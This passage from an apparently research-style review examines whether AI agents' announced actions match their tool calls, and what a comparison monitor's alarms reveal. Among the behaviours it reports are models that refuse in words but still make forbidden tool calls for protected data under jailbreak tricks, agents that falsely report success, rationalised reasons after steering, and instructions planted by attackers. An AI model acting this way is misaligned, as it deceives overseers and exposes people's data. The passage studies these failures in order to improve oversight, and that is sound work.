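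| Model and point of measurement | Probe (AUROC) | Text alone (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after reasoning | 0.976 | |
| Model trained to answer directly, at the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the model reasoned, the probe did barely better than the text alone. It stayed near that level for most of the reasoning and improved sharply at the end. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately, the decision was almost perfectly readable at the prompt.

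The high score after reasoning is less informative than it looks, because the model has usually written down its conclusion by then and the probe may be detecting that. Mendi and Bent therefore also cut the reasoning short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the apparent dependence on reasoning was a reaction to the broken format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions modestly but reliably back towards the originals. The conversations were synthetic, and the full set of probe tests covered only this model.

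Okcu and colleagues tracked the decision more closely by interrupting the agent's reasoning at 98,310 points and forcing it to choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. On average, its preferred move changed six times before it settled, and the median settling point was about halfway through the reasoning.

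They also found 753 decisions in which the reasoning explicitly stated the choice. In all but a few, the preference had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. The decision therefore came well after the prompt but before the words that declared it. However, "settled" means only that, in hindsight, the forced choice didn't change again, though something might still have changed it.

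### What happens when someone changes the words

If the words merely report a decision that the model has already made, replacing them should not change the action. Okcu and colleagues tested this by combining the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, and again forcing the model to choose. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was transplanted. It gave the move that it had originally made on that grid an average of 0.13 to 0.17.

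A second test more closely resembled an announced decision. Researchers added one sentence to the model's own reasoning, stating that its second-favourite move was the correct one. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the added sentence changed the forced choice every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence still changed the choice in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6 percent. The model had to choose immediately after the insertion, with no chance to notice the mistake and reason its way back, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a stray sentence in normal use.

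Editing the activations had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Even replacing all the activations at one layer for the last twelve reasoning tokens redirected the move in only 20.8 percent of cases. Okcu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the activations are irrelevant, since they tried only certain layers and edits, and the words can affect the move only through activations.

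In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) transplanted reasoning in agents that manage files. The agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had changed but didn't give the new state, so the agent had to work it out from the history. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, let the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning.

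Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in these pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, although the prompt still showed that the file was locked. It moved the file about as often, in 45 pairs, when it had the same reasoning and the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs when its reasoning was swapped in the same way.

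The results were less consistent when the lock had changed since the start. Swapping the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's violations from 4 to 39 in 122 pairs, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's only from 7 to 12 in 303. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file, regardless of its reasoning, so the swap had little effect.

Mouseli and Moayedi also edited only the sentences about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning intact. Only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. The action appears to depend more on what the reasoning concludes the agent should do than on the facts it cites. An announcement states what the agent is going to do, which is some reason to expect it to influence the action, even though it is short.

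In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect in models that drive cars. In one task, the model had to choose a direction, and they scored its choices with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that didn't fit the scene, the score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. When they kept its own reasoning but reversed the direction words, the score was 16.80 percent. They take the second result to show that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning rather than its surface wording, but a model that just copied direction words into its answer would fail in the same way.

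The other task suggests that the model copies from its reasoning. When the model had to draw a path to a target, the mismatched reasoning increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A model can copy the word "left" from its reasoning, but it can't do that with a series of coordinates. Tool calls probably fall between these two cases. An announcement can supply the single word that decides between listing and deleting, but a complicated script contains much that no announcement mentions.

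Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, so that the model decided first and the explanation couldn't influence the action. The direction score rose to 74.50 percent, compared with 73.49 percent for a model with no explanations. In a separate test with a robot arm, the success rate was 62.0 percent without reasoning, 67.1 percent with reasoning first and 69.2 percent with the decision first.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these models differed in training as well as in order. A fairer comparison comes from one driving model that they trained on an equal mixture of both orders. It scored 74.04 percent when it decided first and 71.71 percent when it reasoned first. Blanking out its reasoning lowered the log-probability of the correct decision by 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the model that had always reasoned first. How strongly words guide the action that follows them may therefore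 depend on the model's training.

### Why early and late findings can both hold

Qwen3-8B made its decisions at different points in two studies. When Gong and colleagues ran it without reasoning, its decision to call a tool was in place by the end of the prompt, but when Mendi and Bent ran it with reasoning, its decision to speak emerged only during the reasoning. A model that must answer at once has to decide by the end of the prompt because it has no later chance to. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift. The best place to look for signs that a model was about to call a tool needlessly or omit a necessary call was the end of the prompt when reasoning was off and the end of the reasoning when it was on.

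The task also matters, because a model can often tell from a request whether any tool fits it, but has to work out a file's lock status after several changes. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted directly, and in about 2 percent when it reasoned. The model needed to reason to follow the rule reliably, so the correct action could hardly have been fixed in advance.

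Researchers also use "decision" to mean different things. An agent could decide early to use some tool, and only later decide which one and with what arguments. Bai and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Qwen3-32B could rarely give the exact details of its next call before reasoning but nearly always could at the end. The build-folder agent may well decide early to do something with the folder, and may choose only later between listing and deleting it.

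Finally, a probe may pick up something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several possible answers, which the models discussed by name before choosing one. They trained two probes on the same position, one token before the model named a wrong candidate. One predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted the model's final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6 percent of the time and the second 22.1 percent, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. A probe could identify it 18.2 percent of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 85.7 percent of the time one token before.

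Han and colleagues also report a contrasting result on multiple-choice questions, where a different type of probe predicted Qwen3-8B's final answer much better than the baseline before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and probe all changed together, so they can't say which change explains the difference. They note that an answer can be readable early on easy questions while a probe elsewhere detects only the next word.

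The activations just before "I will list the files" must contain whatever the model needs to write "list", so a probe that finds "list" there hasn't necessarily found a decision to run a list command. In an exploratory test on puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70.0 percent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases. An announcement is more of a commitment than a passing mention in the middle of a puzzle, but the activations that produce it could also have little effect on the tool call that follows.

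The experiments suggest that a model's inclination to use a tool is often set before it writes anything, but that when it has to work out which action is right, the action usually depends on what it has written. The evidence for the second finding comes mainly from small open models and from text that researchers inserted, so it is still unclear how strongly a leading model's own announcements guide its tool calls.

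### Whether an early decision counts against the intention reading

A model's announcement can express an intention even if the model made its decision earlier. People also decide things before they say them. A shopper may decide at breakfast to buy butter and write it on his list at noon. The list still expresses his intention, and the earlier decision does not make it a rationalisation. An early decision even supports reading the announcement as a statement of intention, because it gives the announcement something to express.

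*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to refuse harmful requests, similarly allows that an early readable decision need not be a fault, because some requests are clear enough to settle at once. It adds that thinking should generally be able to change what the model does. That is reasonable to expect of reasoning, since its purpose is to work out what to do. But an announcement is meant to tell the developer what the agent has worked out, and it can do that without changing the agent's action.

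The intention reading would face a serious problem if an agent's announcement came from one state and its action from another. Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering doesn't show this. When they steered Qwen3-4B towards a tool call, its reasoning shifted along with its action, so it argued for setting the volume and then set it. It correctly stated what it would do but gave false reasons for doing it. A comparison monitor checks only the action, so this kind of rationalisation wouldn't cause a false match. It is a bigger problem for Anscombe's test of asking "Why?", because an agent that invents a reason for whatever it is about to do would always pass.

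The transplants are also more compatible with the intention reading than they first appear. If someone secretly swaps the shopper's list for another and he buys what the new list says, the list was guiding him. Swapping the detective's list would not change what the shopper buys. In this respect, a model's written conclusions behave like the shopper's list. But a shopper who had really decided on butter might notice that the new list said margarine and question it. Qwen3-8B often moved the file even though its prompt contained the evidence that the file was locked.

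This suggests that the models lack firmness. On Bratman's account, someone with an intention doesn't drop it without a reason. Okcu and colleagues' added sentence gave no reason, only an assertion, and it overturned most choices even when the model had seemed almost certain. However, the sentence appeared among the model's own thoughts, where a person would also be inclined to trust it. The model also resisted more when its preference was stronger, which fits the idea that something like commitment comes in degrees. But a model that merely continues its text could show the same pattern if some continuations are harder to dislodge than others. The prediction reading therefore remains possible too, with the announcement partly causing the action it predicts.

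None of these studies steered an agent just before it announced a specific step and then measured the effect on both the announcement and the call. A researcher could do this with a direction that separates listing from deleting, applied only until the announcement begins. Steering might change both the announcement and the call. In that case, if the call still changed when the researcher restored the original announcement, a single earlier state would be producing both, as the intention reading predicts. If restoring the announcement also restored the original call, the announcement itself would be determining the action. If steering changed the announcement but not the call, the announcement would be a poor guide to what the agent had decided to do, even if the two often matched.

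## How often announcements and actions differ, and why

An overseer can count how often an agent's announcements and actions differ, whether the announcement causes the action or only forecasts it. She most needs to know the *benign mismatch rate*, which is the share of steps where the two differ during ordinary work, when the agent has no harmful purpose. Published figures that bear on this rate range from under 1 percent to almost 90 percent. Much of this variation arises because researchers counted different things as announcements, from one word to a plan of more than ten steps, and examined different links between reasoning and effect.

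### A decision and the move that follows it

The lowest rates come from Wang's poker experiment. Each of three models played 200 hands of Texas Hold'em against copies of itself, and every player started each hand with 10,000 chips so early losses couldn't affect later play. The four players had different instructions, and one had to think step by step, write its decision on a dedicated line, and then give its move in a format the game software could read. The table shows how often the decision and the move differed, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

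| Model | Mismatches, decision taken from free text | Mismatches, decision taken from the dedicated line | Responses with a readable line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (20.7–33.1) | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0–26.6) | 1.8% (0.9–3.5) | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 1.4% (0.9–2.2) | 62% |

The free-text rates are so high because that method often picked out a move the player mentioned but rejected. It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

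Haiku's two rates probably come from different decisions. The narrow interval around 0.7 percent implies roughly 1,900 decisions, but Haiku's step-by-step player made only 387. The 0.7 percent figure therefore seems to come from a second run with more structured instructions. This makes Flash-Lite the fairer comparison of the two methods, and its rate also fell by a factor of twelve.

Mismatch rates of 1 or 2 percent are probably close to the lowest an overseer can hope for, because the players had only four moves to choose from, received no new information between the decision and the move, and only had to repeat one word. DeepSeek-Reasoner's true rate could be higher than reported, because it often ended its turn before writing the line and Wang had to leave those responses out.

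The reasoning behind the announced decisions was much less reliable. In the second run, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. Wang compared each decision with a reference move calculated from 500 simulated deals. Haiku's decision differed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 complete responses, and Wang could trace the cause in 653 of them. In 37.8 percent of these 653, Haiku had misjudged its chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points, and another 28.8 percent were close calls. In the remaining 218, Haiku estimated its chance soundly and stated the rule correctly, but announced a decision that didn't follow from them.

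Those 218 cases are 11.3 percent of the complete responses, so Haiku contradicted its own rule about 16 times as often as it contradicted its announced decision. In all but one of them it was too cautious, typically because it called its hand "marginal" and decided against raising. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out such caveats, the share fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1 percent of its responses, and most of its errors came from poor estimates. A monitor comparing announced decisions with actions would therefore have been checking the most reliable step in the process.

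### Announcements in free text

Few agents announce their next action on a dedicated line, and the mismatch rates that researchers get from free text are higher and harder to interpret. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate phone apps by looking at a screenshot, reasoning in words, and then tapping or typing. A second model read the reasoning and inferred which action it implied. Dong and colleagues counted an *execution gap* whenever the reasoning implied the correct action but the agent did something else. On one set of Android tasks, the gap shrank as models got larger, but it still exceeded 10 percent of steps for the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters.

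Part of this gap is surely real. Writing "tap the confirm button" is easier than giving the button's correct position on the screen, and the gap was especially large when models without the relevant training had to use unfamiliar Chinese apps. But the second model also saw the screenshot, so it could have worked out the correct action even when the reasoning was vague, which would make the gap look larger. The second model was accurate when checked against human judgments, but Dong and colleagues had dropped the cases on which their annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hard ones. The measure also misses steps where the reasoning implies one wrong action and the agent takes a different wrong one.

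The definition of a mismatch also affects the rate. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines one as an action that doesn't fit the purpose stated in the reasoning step just before it, but its test also requires the action to advance the task. Announcing a pointless file listing and then running it would therefore count as a mismatch. The scheme that Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave their judging model suits a comparison monitor better. It separates four cases: the agent calls a different tool from the one it announced, calls the right tool with different arguments, never makes the announced call, or makes a call it didn't announce. The judge must not report a missing call merely because the agent kept thinking before making it, or an unannounced call if an earlier turn of the conversation explains it.

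*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports a mismatch that looks far more alarming. The researchers asked six models for protected data such as patient records, often using tricks known to get around safety training. Every model sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check first that the request was authorised.

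Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which came after all the tool calls, so these refusals were not announcements. A model that fetched the records and then declined to hand them over would count as a case, and so would one that truthfully reported that it couldn't help because the harness had blocked its call. The attempted calls are still a safety problem, but a comparison monitor needs a statement made before the call, and these figures don't measure how often the models made one.

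### Plans of several steps

Oota and colleagues tested longer announcements. Three models each declared a plan before starting a task. The plan stayed in the prompt while the model worked one step at a time, but nothing forced the model to follow it. The tasks were simulated household chores (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). A rule-based verifier counted a plan as kept only if it found all the steps it could score, in order. This table gives the percentage of runs in which the model kept its plan, overall and by the number of steps declared.

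| Benchmark and model | Overall | Up to 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0* | 0.0* |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0* |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
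| Mind2Web, Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0* |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

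*Very few plans of this length.

According to the paper's abstract, agents kept 22 to 45 percent of their plans on three of the benchmarks. The range should be 12 to 45 percent, because the abstract leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. The paper's text and table also give different figures for WebArena. The text gives rates of 65.6 to 69.1 percent and describes the plans as short, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. In the table, the rates run from 42.2 to 67.9 percent and the plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, longer than on SWE-bench.

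Short plans alone can't explain why the agents did better on WebArena. DeepSeek-V4 kept 64.1 percent of its six- and seven-step plans on WebArena and 15.5 percent on SWE-bench. The gap must also come from the tasks or from the verifier, which uses different matching rules for each benchmark.

The verifier's standard is also strict, because a single missing step spoils the plan. If an agent carries out each step as declared with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then for a plan of *n* steps:

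*probability of keeping the whole plan = pⁿ*

An agent that follows 80 percent of its steps would fully follow only 33 percent of its five-step plans and 11 percent of its ten-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern well. Its 36.7 percent at four to five steps implies a *p* of about 0.8, which predicts a little under a quarter at six to seven steps, and the actual figure was 21.4 percent. Gemma's results don't fit, because the same calculation predicts 36 percent and the actual figure was 4.8 percent. Slips as rare as those in poker can't explain these results either, because an agent that followed 98 percent of its steps would fully follow 82 percent of its ten-step plans, far more than any of these models did.

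Some of the longest plans listed alternatives, not steps to carry out in full. In a mode called "search", an agent might write down one route in case the tomato is in the fridge and another in case it is on the countertop. Once it finds the tomato on the countertop, it has no reason to follow the fridge route. DeepSeek-V4's search plans on ALFWorld averaged almost 17 steps, and it kept none of them. But agents often broke simple step-by-step plans too. The same model's step-by-step plans averaged 5.3 steps, and it kept 30.5 percent.

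Oota and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the household runs, and the two agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. The verifier's agreement with each judge was similar (0.31 and 0.34). The verifier is therefore roughly as good as a second human judge, but people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. The fall with plan length is more reliable than any single percentage because it appears for every model on every benchmark.

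### Enforcing the plan

In another condition, software carried out the structure of the plan instead of leaving it to the model, and DeepSeek-V4's success on the household tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.92. However, the details don't support the conclusion that agents do much better when they are made to follow their stated plans.

| How DeepSeek-V4 worked on ALFWorld | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
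| No declared plan | 0.440 |
| Declared plan, not enforced | 0.480 |
| Fixed plan, enforced without revision | 0.556 |
| Plan revised as needed after each step | 0.633 |
| Plan divided into subgoals for separate workers | 0.840 |
| Several plans tried from a fresh start, best result chosen | 0.918 |
| Three attempts without a plan, best result chosen | 0.526 |

Holding the agent to one fixed plan added less than 0.08. The 0.92 came from the search mode, in which the agent usually carried out three or four complete plans and a judging model picked the best result. Extra attempts don't explain all of that gain, since three attempts without a plan reached only 0.526, and keeping to a declared plan doesn't explain all of it either. Oota and colleagues also picked the best mode in hindsight. When DeepSeek-V4 chose its own mode for each task, it solved 0.721 of the tasks. On SWE-bench, the score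 rose from 0.360 to 0.442, and the model scored 0.384 with no plan.

Even when software enforces the order of the steps in a plan, the agent can run out of permitted moves before it reaches the last step. With fixed plans, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step in 58.7 percent of the household tasks and 1.0 percent of the software repairs.

### Plans that someone else wrote

Departures from a plan are easier to explain when a researcher controls the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four models. In most runs, the instructions contained a plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Other versions of the instructions removed a phase, added one, changed the order, repeated the plan every five steps, or gave no plan.

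These departures don't count as mismatches for a comparison monitor, because the agents never said they would follow the plan. An agent can adopt a plan that someone else wrote, but receiving the plan doesn't show that the agent has adopted it. The study is still useful here because it shows what leads agents to depart from a plan in their prompt.

Liu and colleagues score compliance more gently than Oota and colleagues do:

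*compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)*

*Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that occur, *order* is the share that occur in the right sequence, and *fidelity* falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. An agent that finds the code and patches it, but skips both kinds of testing, scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.63. Oota and colleagues' verifier would have counted that plan as broken. When the plan was repeated every five steps, average scores ran from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1's failed runs to 0.92 for Devstral-small's successful ones. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly with the automatic labels behind these scores, no doubt because telling testing from patching is much easier than matching the individual steps of a plan.

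The clearest cause of departures from the plan was habit. Devstral-small went through most of the standard phases even with no plan in the prompt. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway, and when the plan put the patch first, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug before patching. Models apparently learn a routine in training and can follow it instead of the plan they are given.

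Some departures from the standard plan were also sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. It followed the plan slightly less in runs that solved the problem than in runs that didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. It also ran the project's existing tests, a step the plan doesn't mention but a careful programmer would take.

Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan influences an agent less as the agent's record fills up with file contents and error messages. Repeating the plan raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance score and left the other three models' scores about the same. All four models succeeded more often. These results fit the suspicion, but a reminder might also help just by interrupting an agent that is stuck.

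### Calls that change on the way to the program

All these studies examine only the action the model chose. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed tool calls through the harness and the operating system to the program that carries them out. Several pieces of software read and rewrite the command along the way, and any of them can misread a quotation mark or a backslash. For example, an instruction to print the word "test" can lose its quotation marks, and the program then looks for a variable called test.

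The main data were 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company, all on Windows. Rerunning the commands would have been dangerous, so the researchers sent each one along the same path to a stand-in that only reported what it had received. They then used the receiving program's rules to decide whether the command still meant the same thing.

They checked for changes in 11,982 calls that contained at-risk text, such as code, escape sequences (backslash codes for special characters) or very long passages. The path had changed 10.0 percent of these calls, or about 2.5 percent of all calls. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of its 7,491 at-risk calls (12.0 percent). It mostly merged pairs of backslashes into single ones, and in 80.7 percent of those cases the wrong action ran without an error message. It also cut off very long commands, but those failed visibly.

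The 12 percent figure comes from a few people's work on Windows. Two developers from outside the company, also using Windows, had 7 changed calls out of 657 at risk, or about 1 percent. On Linux, Claude Code changed no calls.

Someone who reads only the log will tend to blame the model for such failures. Yang and colleagues examined 102 failures whose cause had been settled by a rerun or by agreement between two human annotators. The path had caused 56 of them. A judging model that read each log in one go blamed the agent's model for 97 of the 102. Two other methods, which went through the log in stages, blamed the path more often but did little better than guessing. One caught 29 of the 56 and wrongly blamed the path for 20 of the other 46. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and a newer model might do better. But the log doesn't record what the program received, so any judge has to infer it.

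The agent sees an error that seems to be about its own text and rewrites a command that was correct. In one test, 13 models had to save a project change with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent reporting success when it had failed.

When faulty software changes an agent's command, a monitor that compares the agent's stated intention with the effects would raise an alarm about an agent that did what it said. Engineers can remove much of this problem without changing the model, for instance by delivering the command in a file that the faulty software doesn't have to interpret. When the researchers made repairs of this kind and replayed the same actions, 137 of the 173 failed test tasks in which a call had been changed succeeded.

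### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Another cause, unrelated to bad intent, is that models break the format for tool calls. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents in long conversations, found that GPT-OSS answered in plain text instead of making the required "finish" call in 56.1 percent of 2,620 dialogues. Under one of Liu and colleagues' plans, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as plain text in 349 cases. An agent that announces an action and then writes the call as plain text seems to have taken no action.

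Chance variation is another cause of mismatches. In the 8,000 runs of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents repeating the same task took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. The announcement may vary along with the action, so the two can still match. But a declared plan is often only one of several courses the agent might take, and the agent can drift into another as it samples each new step. Accuracy was 82 to 87 percent on tasks with at most two sequences and 41 to 65 percent on tasks with four or more, so these mismatches are probably more common on tasks the agent finds difficult.

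A model's actions may also differ from its judgments because it acts without reasoning first. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgments about whether they needed a tool with what they did. On tasks that required one, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning often judged correctly that it needed the tool and then didn't call it. Such cases outnumbered the reverse by 42.58 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in the version that reasons. Reasoning nearly eliminated this imbalance, but the small difference doesn't show that mismatches were rare, only that the two kinds were about equally common.

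The table collects the innocent causes and applies them to the agent that is tidying the build folder.

| Cause | How it might look | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misreads the announcement | The agent writes "I could delete these, but I will list them first", and the monitor extracts "delete" | A dedicated line for the decision |
| The monitor asks the wrong question | The agent lists the files as announced, and the judge objects that this didn't help | A test of fit alone |
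| The model breaks the call format | The list command appears as ordinary text and never runs | A harness that recognises misplaced calls |
| The model gets the details wrong | It means the build folder but types the path of another | A check that the path matches the announcement |
| The model acts without reasoning | It says it should look before deleting, and doesn't look | Reasoning before the call |
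| Sampling picks an unlikely action | The same prompt leads to a listing in most runs and a deletion in a few | Less random sampling |
| A trained habit takes over | It runs the tests first, because it nearly always does | Plans that fit the model's routine |
| The plan has faded from view | It announced a backup sixty steps ago and never makes one | Periodic reminders |
| New information justifies a change | It finds a handwritten report and leaves the folder alone | A way to announce a revised plan |
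| The agent runs out of moves | It reaches the step limit before the last two steps | A larger budget or a shorter plan |
| The path alters the call | The folder's name loses a backslash and the command fails | Delivery of the command in a file |

### Why the next step holds and the long plan does not

Agents nearly always do what they have just announced on a dedicated line, but they often don't carry out a plan of more than a few steps. This contrast rests partly on comparing poker with household chores, which were studied with different models and measures. The phone agents also sometimes got even the next step wrong when the action was hard to specify. But the effect of length also appears within Oota and colleagues' experiment, where the models and the verifier stayed the same.

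If announcements express intentions, an agent that announces its next step has already decided on it and has no time to forget it or reconsider. A long plan leaves more room for sensible revision. An agent that plans a household chore before looking around the room has to guess where things are, so many of its departures from the plan may be reasonable. Habit is harder to explain this way. If an agent abandons its own plans for its routine as easily as agents abandoned the plans that Liu and colleagues supplied, its plans are not as firm as intentions.

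Treating announcements as predictions explains the pattern without assuming that the model changes its mind, because predictions get less accurate further ahead. Just before a call, the model has nearly all the text that will determine the call. To predict the tenth step from the start, it would also have to predict nine tool results. This explanation can also account for WebArena if tool results there are easier to predict.

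If announcing an action makes an agent more likely to take it, distance matters for another reason, because an announcement just before the call may influence it more than one written sixty steps earlier. The effect of reminders fits this idea, because repeating a plan shouldn't make it more accurate if it is only a forecast. However, the developer supplied the plan in those runs, and repeating an instruction would naturally make a model more likely to follow it. Where the harness holds the agent to its plan, the steps come in order because the harness enforces that order.

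A researcher could distinguish between the two simple readings by sorting departures according to what happened after the agent declared its plan. An agent should keep to an intention through an uneventful stretch of work, however long, whereas small uncertainties in a forecast add up even when nothing unexpected happens. The household simulation would suit this test well, because the researcher could place every object where the plan assumes it to be and see whether the agent still departs from ten-step plans. If it does, new information can't explain the departures.

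## What a mismatch tells an overseer

The comparison monitor raises an alarm because the agent said it would list the files in the build folder and then issued a delete command. The overseer wants to know how likely the step is to be harmful, meaning that it serves a harmful purpose of either the agent or an attacker who planted instructions in a file. To estimate this, she needs only the share of steps that are harmful and the mismatch rates on harmful and benign steps. She doesn't need to decide whether the agent's statement was an intention or a prediction.

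### How far one alarm should raise suspicion

Let *h* be the share of steps that are harmful, *a* the mismatch rate on harmful steps, and *b* the benign mismatch rate. Harmful steps with an alarm then make up a share *ha* of all steps, and benign steps with an alarm make up *(1 − h)b*. The chance that an alarm comes from a harmful step is therefore:

*chance of harm after an alarm = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)*

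This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm:

*odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (a / b)*

The *likelihood ratio* is *a / b*. If a monitor fires on 90 percent of harmful steps and 90 percent of benign ones, the ratio is 1 and its alarms give no information about whether a step is harmful.

As an illustration, suppose that 1 step in 10,000 is harmful, with a mismatch rate of 30 percent on harmful steps and 1 percent on benign ones. Only the last figure has much basis in measurement. It lies within the range that Wang found for poker decisions written on a dedicated line. A million steps would then look like this:

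| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 30 |
| Benign | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,029 |

The chance of harm after an alarm is 30 in 10,029, or about 0.3 percent. That is thirty times the chance before the alarm, but 997 of every 1,000 alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, because the monitor misses 70 of the 100 harmful steps. A step without an alarm still has a 1 in 14,000 chance of being harmful.

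Now suppose the monitor uses a free-text parser that misfires on 24 percent of benign steps. If it still fires on 30 percent of harmful steps, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, and an alarm raises the chance of harm only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,000. This slightly understates the alarm's value, because the parser would presumably misfire on harmful steps too. If it misfires on 24 percent of all steps that have no real mismatch, the chance of harm after an alarm is about 1 in 5,300, so the alarm is still of little use.

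People tend to get this kind of calculation wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer, about 7 percent of those who test positive have it. Physicians often estimate 80 percent instead.

*StepShield* (2026) calculated the share of correct alarms for two monitors of AI agents, using a test set in which 8.1 percent of cases were rogue, a rate the paper describes as realistic. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4 percent of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the others, so about 60 percent of its alarms were correct. A pattern-matching monitor caught 86 percent but wrongly flagged 78 percent of the others, so only about 9 percent of its alarms were correct. If only 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, 0.17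 percent of the language model's alarms would be correct.

Catching more harmful steps can't solve this problem. In the illustration, even if the monitor flagged every harmful step, the chance that a flagged step was harmful would rise only from 0.3 to 1 percent. For half of all alarms to be true, the benign mismatch rate would have to fall to 0.003 percent, far below any rate researchers have measured. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same difficulty in predicting which defendants will commit violence, which is also rare.

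An overseer can do more by concentrating on steps where harm is more common. Suppose 1 in 100 delete commands were harmful when the agent had just read a web page from an unknown source. The same alarm on one of those commands would then mean a 23 percent chance of harm.

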